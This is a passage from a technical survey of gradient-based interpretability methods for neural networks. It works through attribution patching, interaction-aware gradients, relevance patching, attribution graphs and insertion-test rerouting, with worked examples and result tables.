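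The built-in concepts did not automatically give control over the model either. After pretraining, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the text towards a concept by adding its direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. This brought out the concept more strongly than a written prompt did, but it made the text worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They traced the failure to the fact that training had not included such additions, and extra training on them improved the results.

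The module explains only the last step, from h to the logits. To trace an output back through the transformer to the words of the prompt, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, one of the post-hoc methods they criticise. Their baseline is the embedding of the mask token (the list of numbers that represents it). This improves on a vector of zeros because the model has learned to treat a mask as missing information. But the model was trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to word, although they describe the whole path as states it was trained on. The method takes most of its gradients in between, at blends of mask and word that were not part of training.

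## 2025–2026: Gradients through attention and normalisation in language models

The pullback raises the question of what to hold fixed when explaining an output. Researchers face the same question when they score a language model's internal components. They can check these scores more directly than someone looking at a saliency map can, by changing a component, running the rest of the model and measuring the effect on the output. In several experiments from 2025, altered gradients predicted these effects better than exact gradients did.

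### Patching and its gradient estimate

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP blocks, which are small networks, process each token's stream separately. Every head and block adds its output to the stream, which later heads and blocks take as input.

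*Activation patching* measures how much a component matters to some behaviour. Suppose a model completes "After Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Ann". A researcher runs the model on a second prompt with the names swapped and saves one component's activation, the list of numbers it outputs. The researcher then inserts that activation into the run on the original prompt and measures how much the gap between the logits for "Ann" and "Tom" changes.

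This takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has a great many. *Attribution patching* estimates the same changes from the gradient:

estimated change in output = (activation on the second prompt − original activation) · gradient

The dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

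### Attention self-repair

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue that the exact gradient underestimates the importance of components that interact with each other. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass through the attention softmax, layer normalisation and multiplications.

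The softmax correction addresses a problem they discovered. An attention head gives every position j a score a_j, the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from position j. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights s_j, which add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its position's weight.

Let z be the model's output and let g_k be its derivative with respect to the weight s_k. Raising the score a_j raises s_j at the rate s_j·(1 − s_j) and lowers each other weight s_k at the rate s_j·s_k. By the chain rule,

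∂z/∂a_j = s_j·(1 − s_j)·g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j·s_k·g_k

Since the weights add up to 1, the factor 1 − s_j equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j·Σ_{k≠j} s_k·(g_j − g_k)

The gradient of a score therefore depends on how much the positions differ in their effect on the output. If all the positions with sizeable weights carry the same information, their values of g are equal and the gradient is close to zero.

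Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0]. If the head's output is also the model's output, then z = 1 and the derivatives with respect to the weights are [1, 1, 0]. The gradient of the first score is

0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

Raising the first score moves weight from the second position to the first. Both positions have the same value, so the output doesn't change, even though the first position supplies half of it.

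A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The gradient of the first score is then about 0.005. Removing that score lowers the output only from 0.99 to 0.98, because almost all of its weight moves to the second position. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0. The small gradient correctly indicates that neither score matters much alone, but someone who added up the separate effects would conclude that the two scores hardly matter together.

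Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair* and compare it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him, stopping one soldier doesn't save him, so neither soldier appears to have caused his death.

They examined the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models to see how common self-repair is. They counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the values of g at those positions varied by less than 10% of their mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

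GIM's correction divides the scores by 2 before the softmax, but only in the backward pass. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values contribute more to the gradient. In the example, the flattened weights are about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.031, six times the exact one. In the cases of self-repair, the corrected gradient matched the effect of removing both scores better than the exact gradient did. Edin and colleagues developed the correction by trial and error, and chose the divisor 2 based on results for one model on two datasets.

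### Products and normalisation

GIM's correction for multiplication deals with double counting. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the same residual stream. In an example from Edin and colleagues that uses single numbers, the stream is X = 3, the query is Q = 4X = 12 and the key is K = 5X = 15, so the score is A = 12 × 15 = 180. By the product rule, the gradient of A with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120. Setting X to zero lowers A by 180, but multiplying the gradient by X gives a predicted fall of 3 × 120 = 360.

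The prediction is twice too large because the gradient adds the effect of changing Q while K stays at 15 to the effect of changing K while Q stays at 12. If X falls to zero, both factors fall together. GIM therefore divides the gradient by two at each product. This gives the right answer for a fall to zero, but not for every change:

| X falls from 3 to | True fall in A | Exact gradient predicts | Halved gradient predicts |
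|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 11.8 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |

The exact gradient is better until X has lost half its value, after which the halved gradient is better. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero also gives 180, because the gradient averages 60 along the path, but it needs many backward passes.

Edin and colleagues call the halving an oversimplification. The stream is a sum of many components' outputs, and a component may affect the query much more than the key. If it affects only the query, the product is linear in that component's output, so the exact gradient gives the correct estimate and halving the gradient halves that estimate.

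The remaining correction concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a head or block reads it. It subtracts the mean μ of the numbers in the stream, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift:

LN(x) = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

Since σ depends on the whole stream, each component affects how much all the others are scaled. Suppose two components each add (1.5, −1.5) to an otherwise empty stream, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The total is (3, −3), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). If we remove one component, the total falls to (1.5, −1.5) and σ falls to 1.5, so the result is still (1, −1). If we remove both, the result is (0, 0).

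The exact gradient gives both components a score of zero. GIM instead treats σ as a constant in the backward pass, which is called freezing layer normalisation. With σ fixed at 3, each component gets credit for (0.5, −0.5). These credits add up to the effect of removing both components, but neither equals the effect of removing only one.

### How well GIM predicts interventions

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for finding circuits. A *circuit* is a small set of components, or of connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. The tasks were simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, and choosing the right name, as in the example with Ann and Tom. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

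The benchmark keeps the connections that a method scores highest (the circuit), replaces the activations on all the others with those from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The value is 0 if the circuit preserves none of the preference and 1 if the preference is as strong as in the full model. The main score, CPR, averages this value over circuits of different sizes. Another score, CMD, is the average distance from 1.

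| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM clearly leads on CPR but only ties on CMD. A CPR of 2.13 means that the circuits preferred the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did, because they left out connections that work against that answer. A method therefore scores well on CPR by telling helpful connections from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues object that CMD ignores the signs of the scores and so penalises methods that correctly identify harmful connections. The objection is fair, but CPR still doesn't measure how closely a circuit resembles the model.

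The benchmark also includes results for real patching of one connection at a time, which is too slow for the larger models. On the name task, patching had a CPR of 2.30 for GPT-2 and 1.21 for a small Qwen model, compared with 2.24 and 2.02 for GIM. On multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model's scores were 0.85 with patching and 2.47 with GIM. So in two of three comparisons, GIM's estimates chose a better circuit than exact measurements of individual connections, which miss the interactions between them.

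They also used GIM to score the tokens of a prompt, with seven language models and six datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with a space, adding one token at a time, and averaged the relative fall in the output to get a measure called *comprehensiveness*. *Sufficiency* is the same average with the lowest-scoring tokens replaced first, so a low value is better. GIM did much better than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in nearly all cases. For a Llama model with one billion parameters answering yes/no questions, GIM had a comprehensiveness of 0.69, compared with 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for Integrated Gradients and 0.26 for DeepLIFT.

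GIM had a much smaller advantage over AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that also halves the scores at products. On comprehensiveness, GIM was better in 17 of the 30 comparisons, worse in 9 and tied in 4. On sufficiency, it was better in 21, worse in 5 and tied in 4.

To find out what each correction contributes, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time for five of the models. The averages of their published scores over those models and the six datasets are:

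| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| No corrections | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Halving and frozen normalisation account for nearly all of the improvement, and neither helps much without the other. The softmax correction adds very little here, although attention self-repair is the paper's main discovery. The correction may contribute more to finding circuits, but the researchers ran this test only on words, to save computing time, and assumed that the results would carry over to circuits.

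### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared altered and exact gradients with real activation patching of individual components. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass, and uses these rules:

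- At layer normalisation, treat σ as a constant.
- At an activation function such as GELU or SiLU, treat the gate as a constant, as the exact pullback does.
- At a linear layer, use the ordinary gradient.
- Where a model multiplies two signals in its MLP blocks, halve the result. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such products, so this rule applied only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models.

RelP's rules for transformers also include one that treats attention weights as constants, but the experiments don't use it. On GPT-2, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only in freezing the normalisation scales and the gates.

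When patching changes an activation by a lot, a frozen gate can estimate the effect more accurately than the exact derivative. If patching moves the input of a SiLU from 2 to −2, its output falls by 2.0. The exact derivative at 2 predicts a fall of 4.4, while the frozen gate predicts 3.5. A frozen normalisation scale is exact whenever patching leaves the stream's standard deviation unchanged.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. The table shows the correlation with real patching, rounded to two decimal places, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

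| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
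| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs, where the exact gradient was nearly useless for GPT-2 Large. For Qwen2-7B, the largest model, even RelP's correlations were only between 0.55 and 0.62, so we can't assume that the method will work as well on models of the size people use today. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all twice the correct size would score just as well.

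Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects in Pythia-70M. The circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten integration steps.

These results bear on the argument that modified gradients describe a surrogate. On GPT-2, RelP's coefficients are the exact gradient of a surrogate, a copy of the network with its normalisation scales and activation gates frozen. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure faithfulness by closeness to the raw gradient, so by their standard RelP is less faithful than attribution patching. Yet the surrogate's gradient predicts the effect of replacing a whole activation in the original model much better than the raw gradient does. The raw gradient is still the best guide to the effect of tiny changes, but activation patching makes larger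 ones.

### Removing normalisation from the model

It is less clear why the altered gradients work. Neel Nanda, a co-author of RelP who introduced attribution patching, had suggested that it fails in the residual stream largely because of layer normalisation. If so, it should work better in a model without layer normalisation.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from GPT-2. They replaced σ with a fixed number in one normalisation layer at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. The finished models predicted text nearly as well. On a filtered collection of text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalisation.

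Baroni and colleagues then compared attribution patching with real patching on 480 prompts for the name task, using the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate. Averaged over layers, the error was slightly larger than in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, but the difference was well within the variation between layers. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause the errors.

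If they are right, frozen normalisation can't explain most of RelP's success on GPT-2 Small, which leaves the frozen gates as the likely cause. This is only an inference, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules separately. The extra training may also have changed how the model uses its other nonlinear parts. GIM's results, in which frozen normalisation helped, don't settle the question because they come from different models and a test that removes many words at once.

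Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from freezing σ when only one component changes. *Direct logit attribution* estimates how much an attention head adds directly to the logit of the correct token, using σ from the original run. They compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating σ. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the version without normalisation, it was zero, because σ no longer changes. Freezing σ can therefore greatly misestimate the effect of removing a single component, as in the example with (1.5, −1.5).

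### Through the softmax or around it

Researchers also disagree about how to handle the softmax. GIM and AttnLRP use different rules to pass scores back through it. An earlier version of LRP for transformers, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values.

Freezing attention has the same drawback here as in the pullback. Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, so CP-LRP assigns them no relevance. Edin and colleagues reject the approach because it discards information that may be crucial.

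*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that bypassing the softmax can give better scores. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets. They measured each token's *leave-one-out* effect, which is how much the output changes when the model can't see that token. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. The gap between the two curves shows how well a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

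| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Gap in cumulative removal, SST | Gap in cumulative removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, bypassing the softmax more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that a linear approximation fails at the softmax when the scores are large but similar, because the attention then looks flat even though removing one input could change the output a lot. On IMDB the two methods are practically equal, so the evidence for bypassing the softmax comes mainly from one dataset and one model.

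The last two columns are more important for the dispute over gradients. Leave-one-out exactly measures the effect of removing each token alone, but both versions of LRP were better guides to removing many tokens. On IMDB, their gaps were more than twice as large as leave-one-out's. A user who wants to know which group of words a classification depends on can therefore do better with a modified backward rule than with an exact measurement of each word separately. The exact gradient is even less suited to that question, because it describes the effects of tiny, separate changes.

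You and colleagues also show that halving at products violates implementation invariance. For the function x1·x2·x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, removing any input lowers the output by 24. But the halving rule gives scores of (6, 6, 12) if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and (12, 6, 6) if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. They also trained two networks that computed the same function of digit images but multiplied their matrices in different orders, and found a correlation of only 0.79 between the networks' AttnLRP scores. GIM and RelP also halve at products, so the same objection applies to them.

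None of these papers establishes a backward rule that is right for every intervention. Edin and colleagues say the joint effect is the right one to estimate when a change would affect several interacting attention scores together, and the separate effect is right otherwise. GIM always assumes that all the interacting scores change. They call this assumption naive, but make it because tracing which scores a change in an early layer would affect becomes impractical in a deep model.

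### How specific the circuits are

A score that predicts the effects of interventions may still reveal little about how a model performs a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of the same task and differ between tasks. They extracted circuits with RelP and with attribution patching based on Integrated Gradients (EAP-IG), for six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

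They did this for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and again for individual neurons within the MLP blocks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

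The circuits made of components are consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks. Removing a different task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next.

The lack of specificity could come from the models rather than the scores. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, which may do general work that every task needs. Removing a task's circuit also usually reduced performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type, so the scores do identify components that matter.

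The disagreement between the two methods is harder to dismiss, because both estimate the effect of patching the same components on the same prompts. Their component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit), while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of backward rule therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, so a researcher who reports a circuit should also report the method.

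### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how the active parts of a model influence one another on a particular prompt. Each node is one of these parts, and each edge carries a score for how much one node contributed to another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew such graphs in work they called circuit tracing. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLP blocks with simpler functions built from features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they fixed the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run, which made the influence of one feature on another linear. Because the attention weights were fixed, the graphs showed what information moved between words but not why the model attended where it did. Later work extended the graphs to attention.

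Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that an attribution graph is not the model's computational graph, because nobody could compute the output from it alone. The edges record how much each input influenced a node on one prompt, but not the function that combines the inputs. For example, suppose a node computes ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. Gradient times input gives edges of 3 and −1, which add up to the node's value of 2. A node that computes x1 − x2 without a ReLU would have the same value and edges. If x1 fell to 0, the first node would return 0 and the second −1, but we couldn't predict which from the graph.

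Bushnaq and colleagues apply this criticism to their own graphs. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts called subcomponents, and use gradients to score the influence of one on another. They warn that these scores can also be wrong about the size of an influence, particularly when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position. If that weight is 0.99, the others add up to only 0.01, so the gradient through the position's attention score is close to zero even if removing the position would change the output completely. The same saturation problem led to DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

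They still consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows. For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gave the word "her" a probability of 0.586. One graph for this prediction had only six subcomponents, which formed two paths. One path carried the information that a princess is female, and the other responded to the verb "lost". Switching off everything outside the graph raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but this does not by itself show that the six subcomponents fully explain the prediction.

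To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to switch off the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents, wholly or in part. The probability of "her" then fell below 0.0005. A graph chosen to withstand this search needed 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. The six subcomponents were enough to produce the word, but the full model also relies on many others to suppress alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues note that such small graphs often perform a task better than the full model, and count this as evidence against the graphs. The same concern applies to circuits with a CPR above 1.

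In another case, the model had to close an angle bracket. In the full model, removing one layer's attention outputs at a single position lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from a graph of 158 subcomponents, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability close to 1.

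## 2025–2026: Testing whether an explanation follows the model's own route

A small graph of a language model can reach the right answer without a part that the full model needs. The same can happen when a researcher removes parts of the input instead of parts of the model, as the standard tests of saliency maps for images do.

### Insertion and deletion

*RISE* (2018) introduced both tests along with the masking method of the same name. It argued that comparing a map with an outline drawn by a person can't show whether the map has found the true cause of the model's decision. The deletion test works as follows:

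1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with a neutral reference, such as black, and record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.
3. Repeat until the whole image is gone.
4. Average the recorded probabilities.

A low average is good because it means the prediction collapsed early. Insertion starts from the blank reference and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 after restoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, the insertion score is their average, 0.68. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map can pass even if the sizes of its scores are entirely wrong.

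The results also depend on what replaces the pixels and on the shape of the map. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that zeros can leave unnatural black patches, and that blurring keeps the image's coarse structure but still produces images unlike the data. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because they restore more of the secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image rather than an arbitrary blank one.

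Neither test checks how the network computes the probability. In the small network from the earlier sections, y = 4h1 − h2 + 5h3, starting from (0, 0) and inserting x2 first raises the output from 0 to 4. This increase counts in favor of x2, even though all of it comes from h3, which was off for the original input (2, 1).

We can see the problem by switching off h1, the only unit that pushed up the original output. With only x2 inserted, switching off h1 leaves the output at 4. If we insert x1 first, the output for (2, 0) is 6, and switching off h1 lowers it to −2. Zhang and McMillan call the first case *pathway rerouting*, and their main test for it works similarly.

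### Optimising a map for insertion

Zhang and McMillan optimised saliency maps directly for the insertion score to find out what it rewards. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of an image, each inside the next. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to raise the logit of the predicted class, with a penalty for keeping too much or too little of the image. The saliency map is the average of the five masks.

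Researchers already build explanation methods this way. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion, and they cite earlier methods that optimise the same scores one image at a time. During training they use regions instead of single pixels, partly to avoid pixel-level shortcuts. Zhang and McMillan did not test whether this prevents rerouting.

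On 3,000 ImageNet images, EQO had by far the highest insertion scores in the study, at 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But its maps broke up into scattered fragments, and its deletion scores were the worst in the study on both networks.

These insertion scores can depend very little on the picture, as a test with an all-black image shows. Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on the image once for each of the 999 ImageNet classes other than the one the network already predicted for it. The reference was a uniform grey, so any pattern in the result came from the mask. Given the resulting images, five convolutional networks predicted the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, did so in 99.5%.

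The search can therefore create the evidence for a class by itself. With a real photograph, however, the masks could instead be revealing the right pixels. Zhang and McMillan looked inside the network to examine that case.

### Removing the channels behind the prediction

They first identify which internal features supported the original prediction. In the last block of feature maps (512 channels in VGG16, 2,048 in ResNet50), they set each channel to zero in turn to find the one whose removal lowers the class probability most. They leave that channel at zero and repeat the search until the probability has fallen below half its original value.

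They then repeat the insertion test with all of these channels switched off. The ratio of the two scores is

ρ = insertion score without the channels / ordinary insertion score

If ρ is 0.4, 40% of the insertion score remains after the removal. A value near 1 means the model made its prediction from the partly restored images almost entirely without the channels that supported it on the original image. The list of channels comes from the original image alone, so it is the same for every attribution method.

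EQO had a ρ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison ranged from 0.357 to 0.458. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left ρ at about 0.995 for all of them, so damage to the network alone doesn't explain the drop. In nine tests covering three layers of VGG16 and three stopping points for the removal, EQO's ρ was between 0.73 and 0.92, and no other method's exceeded 0.66.

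This is good evidence of rerouting, although it depends on setting channels to zero, which can put the network in a state that no real image would produce. Zhang and McMillan tried replacing the channels with their mean values, but rejected this because it can inject something resembling a feature and it gave ratios above 1 that are hard to interpret. They have not tried activation patching, which would insert values from another real image.

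A further check compares the activations during the insertion test with those for the original image. At the last block of VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO, 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.98 for the raw gradient. Cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations, separates the methods less clearly. It was 0.344 for EQO, 0.370 for the raw gradient and 0.260 for Integrated Gradients. On ResNet50, EQO had a higher cosine (0.592) than the raw gradient (0.546). The paper describes EQO's cosine as lower than that of the comparison methods, which is inconsistent with its own figures for Integrated Gradients.

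Low similarity is also ambiguous. Every insertion test begins with a blank image, whose activations differ from those of the photograph. If a map restores the prediction slowly, the activations stay different for longer, even when the network never takes another route.

### ClipGrad

Zhang and McMillan's correction, ClipGrad, changes the gradients that guide the search. At each layer, it compares a unit's current activation with its activation for the original image. If the next step would move the activation further from the original value, ClipGrad sets the unit's entry in the gradient to zero. For example, if a unit's activation was 2 for the original image and is now 3, ClipGrad blocks a step that would raise it to 3.1 but allows one that would lower it to 2.9.

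They derive the strictest version, Value Matching, by adding a penalty for departing from the original activations. Let g be the gradient of the loss for one unit, h the unit's original activation and h′ its current one. If the penalty is weighted by the size of g, the combined gradient is

g + |g|·sign(h′ − h)

Gradient descent moves the activation opposite to g. The two terms have the same sign and add up to 2g when that step leads back towards h, and they cancel when it leads away. The factor of 2 only changes the step size, so the rule either keeps or deletes each entry.

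A looser version, Inactivated Binary Matching, only stops the search from raising the activation of units that were off for the original image. Zhang and McMillan note that it resembles guided backpropagation, which also blocks signals according to their sign. But the altered signal is itself the explanation in guided backpropagation, whereas ClipGrad uses it to choose the masks.

The table shows the results on ImageNet, with VGG16 first and ResNet50 second.

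| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ (lower means less rerouting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO with exact gradients | 0.729, 0.849 | 0.185, 0.207 | 0.793, 0.822 |
| EQO with Value Matching | 0.512, 0.590 | 0.117, 0.121 | 0.360, 0.422 |
| EQO with Inactivated Binary Matching | 0.566, 0.626 | 0.081, 0.093 | 0.423, 0.458 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453, 0.563 | 0.102, 0.139 | 0.388, 0.433 |
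| RISE | 0.431, 0.480 | 0.103, 0.125 | 0.357, 0.382 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339, 0.395 | 0.075, 0.117 | 0.347, 0.388 |
| Raw gradient | 0.210, 0.257 | 0.076, 0.125 | 0.339, 0.350 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098, 0.154 | 0.039, 0.065 | 0.357, 0.335 |

The first three rows use the same search and differ only in the gradients that guide it. The search ended up far from the original computation with exact gradients but stayed much closer with altered ones, so altering gradients does not necessarily take an explanation off the model's own route. ClipGrad lowers the insertion score considerably, but both versions still beat Grad-CAM. They also reduced the effect with black images to at most 0.4% of cases.

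ClipGrad keeps activations close to their original values because its rule enforces this. The fall in ρ is better evidence because Zhang and McMillan choose the channels independently of the rule. But a low ρ isn't enough. A third version of ClipGrad, which blocks only decreases below the original activations, had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, yet its search still produced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of cases.

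### Reading the raw gradient's scores

The raw gradient does badly on insertion, scoring less than half as high as Grad-CAM on both networks. But its ρ is the lowest of any method on VGG16 and the second lowest on ResNet50. Taken at face value, these ρ values would make it one of the methods most faithful to the model's route.

The raw gradient's ρ is hard to interpret because ρ is a share of the insertion score, and the raw gradient's insertion score is low. Suppose a ranking restores the prediction only when 90% of the image is back. Nearly all of its insertion score then comes from images that are almost complete. Zhang and McMillan chose the channels so that removing them at least halves the probability for the complete image, so ρ should be about half or less however the map ranks the pixels. Integrated Gradients has an even lower insertion score and a similar ρ. The paper therefore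 leaves these two methods and SmoothGrad out of its main comparison of ρ and gives their figures in the supplement.

The low insertion scores are also hard to interpret, because the insertion test restores pixels on a blank background, while the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the complete photograph.

The deletion test starts from the full photograph, and on this test the raw gradient beats Grad-CAM for both networks. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion scores in the table and the worst insertion scores. The good deletion scores may come partly from the damage that scattered deletions do to an image. Hooker and colleagues found that even random deletions greatly reduce a network's accuracy unless it is retrained, so a scattered map could score well without finding the pixels that mattered most.

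### The vision transformer and other limits

DeiT-Small has no convolutional channels to remove, so Zhang and McMillan masked the image patches that most supported the original prediction. This version of ρ, on which lower scores are better, hardly separated the methods. EQO with exact gradients scored 0.453, slightly better than AttnLRP at 0.467 and SLOC, another attribution method, at 0.462. Value Matching lowered EQO's score to 0.397, but a different transformer method scored 0.364.

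The evidence for rerouting in the transformer therefore comes from the other checks. Value Matching cut the success rate with black images from 99.5% to 0.1%. It also raised the cosine similarity at the last attention module from 0.826 to 0.918, although that module is among those the rule constrains. None of these results shows that AttnLRP reroutes the computation, because masking patches changes both the input and the features that depend on it.

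Zhang and McMillan present their measures as a way to rank methods, not to certify them. They know of no value of ρ at which an explanation stops being faithful, and every insertion step changes the hidden states to some extent. They tested only classifiers that give each image a single label. They demonstrated rerouting with uniform grey, blurred and other plain-coloured references, and more realistic replacements might limit it.

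The choice of reference affects the scores. In a test on 500 images with VGG16, changing the reference from zeros to a blurred copy raised EQO's insertion score from 0.682 to 0.888 and Value Matching's from 0.487 to 0.628. EQO scored higher with both references, but comparing scores across references could easily mislead a user.

Madsen and colleagues, who require that a model be trained on the kinds of changes a test makes, would object to these tests. Ordinary classifiers don't train on half-erased photographs or with channels set to zero, so neither insertion nor ρ would qualify. This requirement would rule out most tests of existing models, but insertion, deletion and ρ do share the weakness of testing a model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

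### Different measures, different rankings

Sarpong and Commey observe that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is to check whether the scores add up to the change in output, which any complete method passes automatically. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter by scoring the same maps on many measures. The benchmark uses 565 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. These are the results for ResNet-50:

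| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Patch removal (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.481 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 1.45 |
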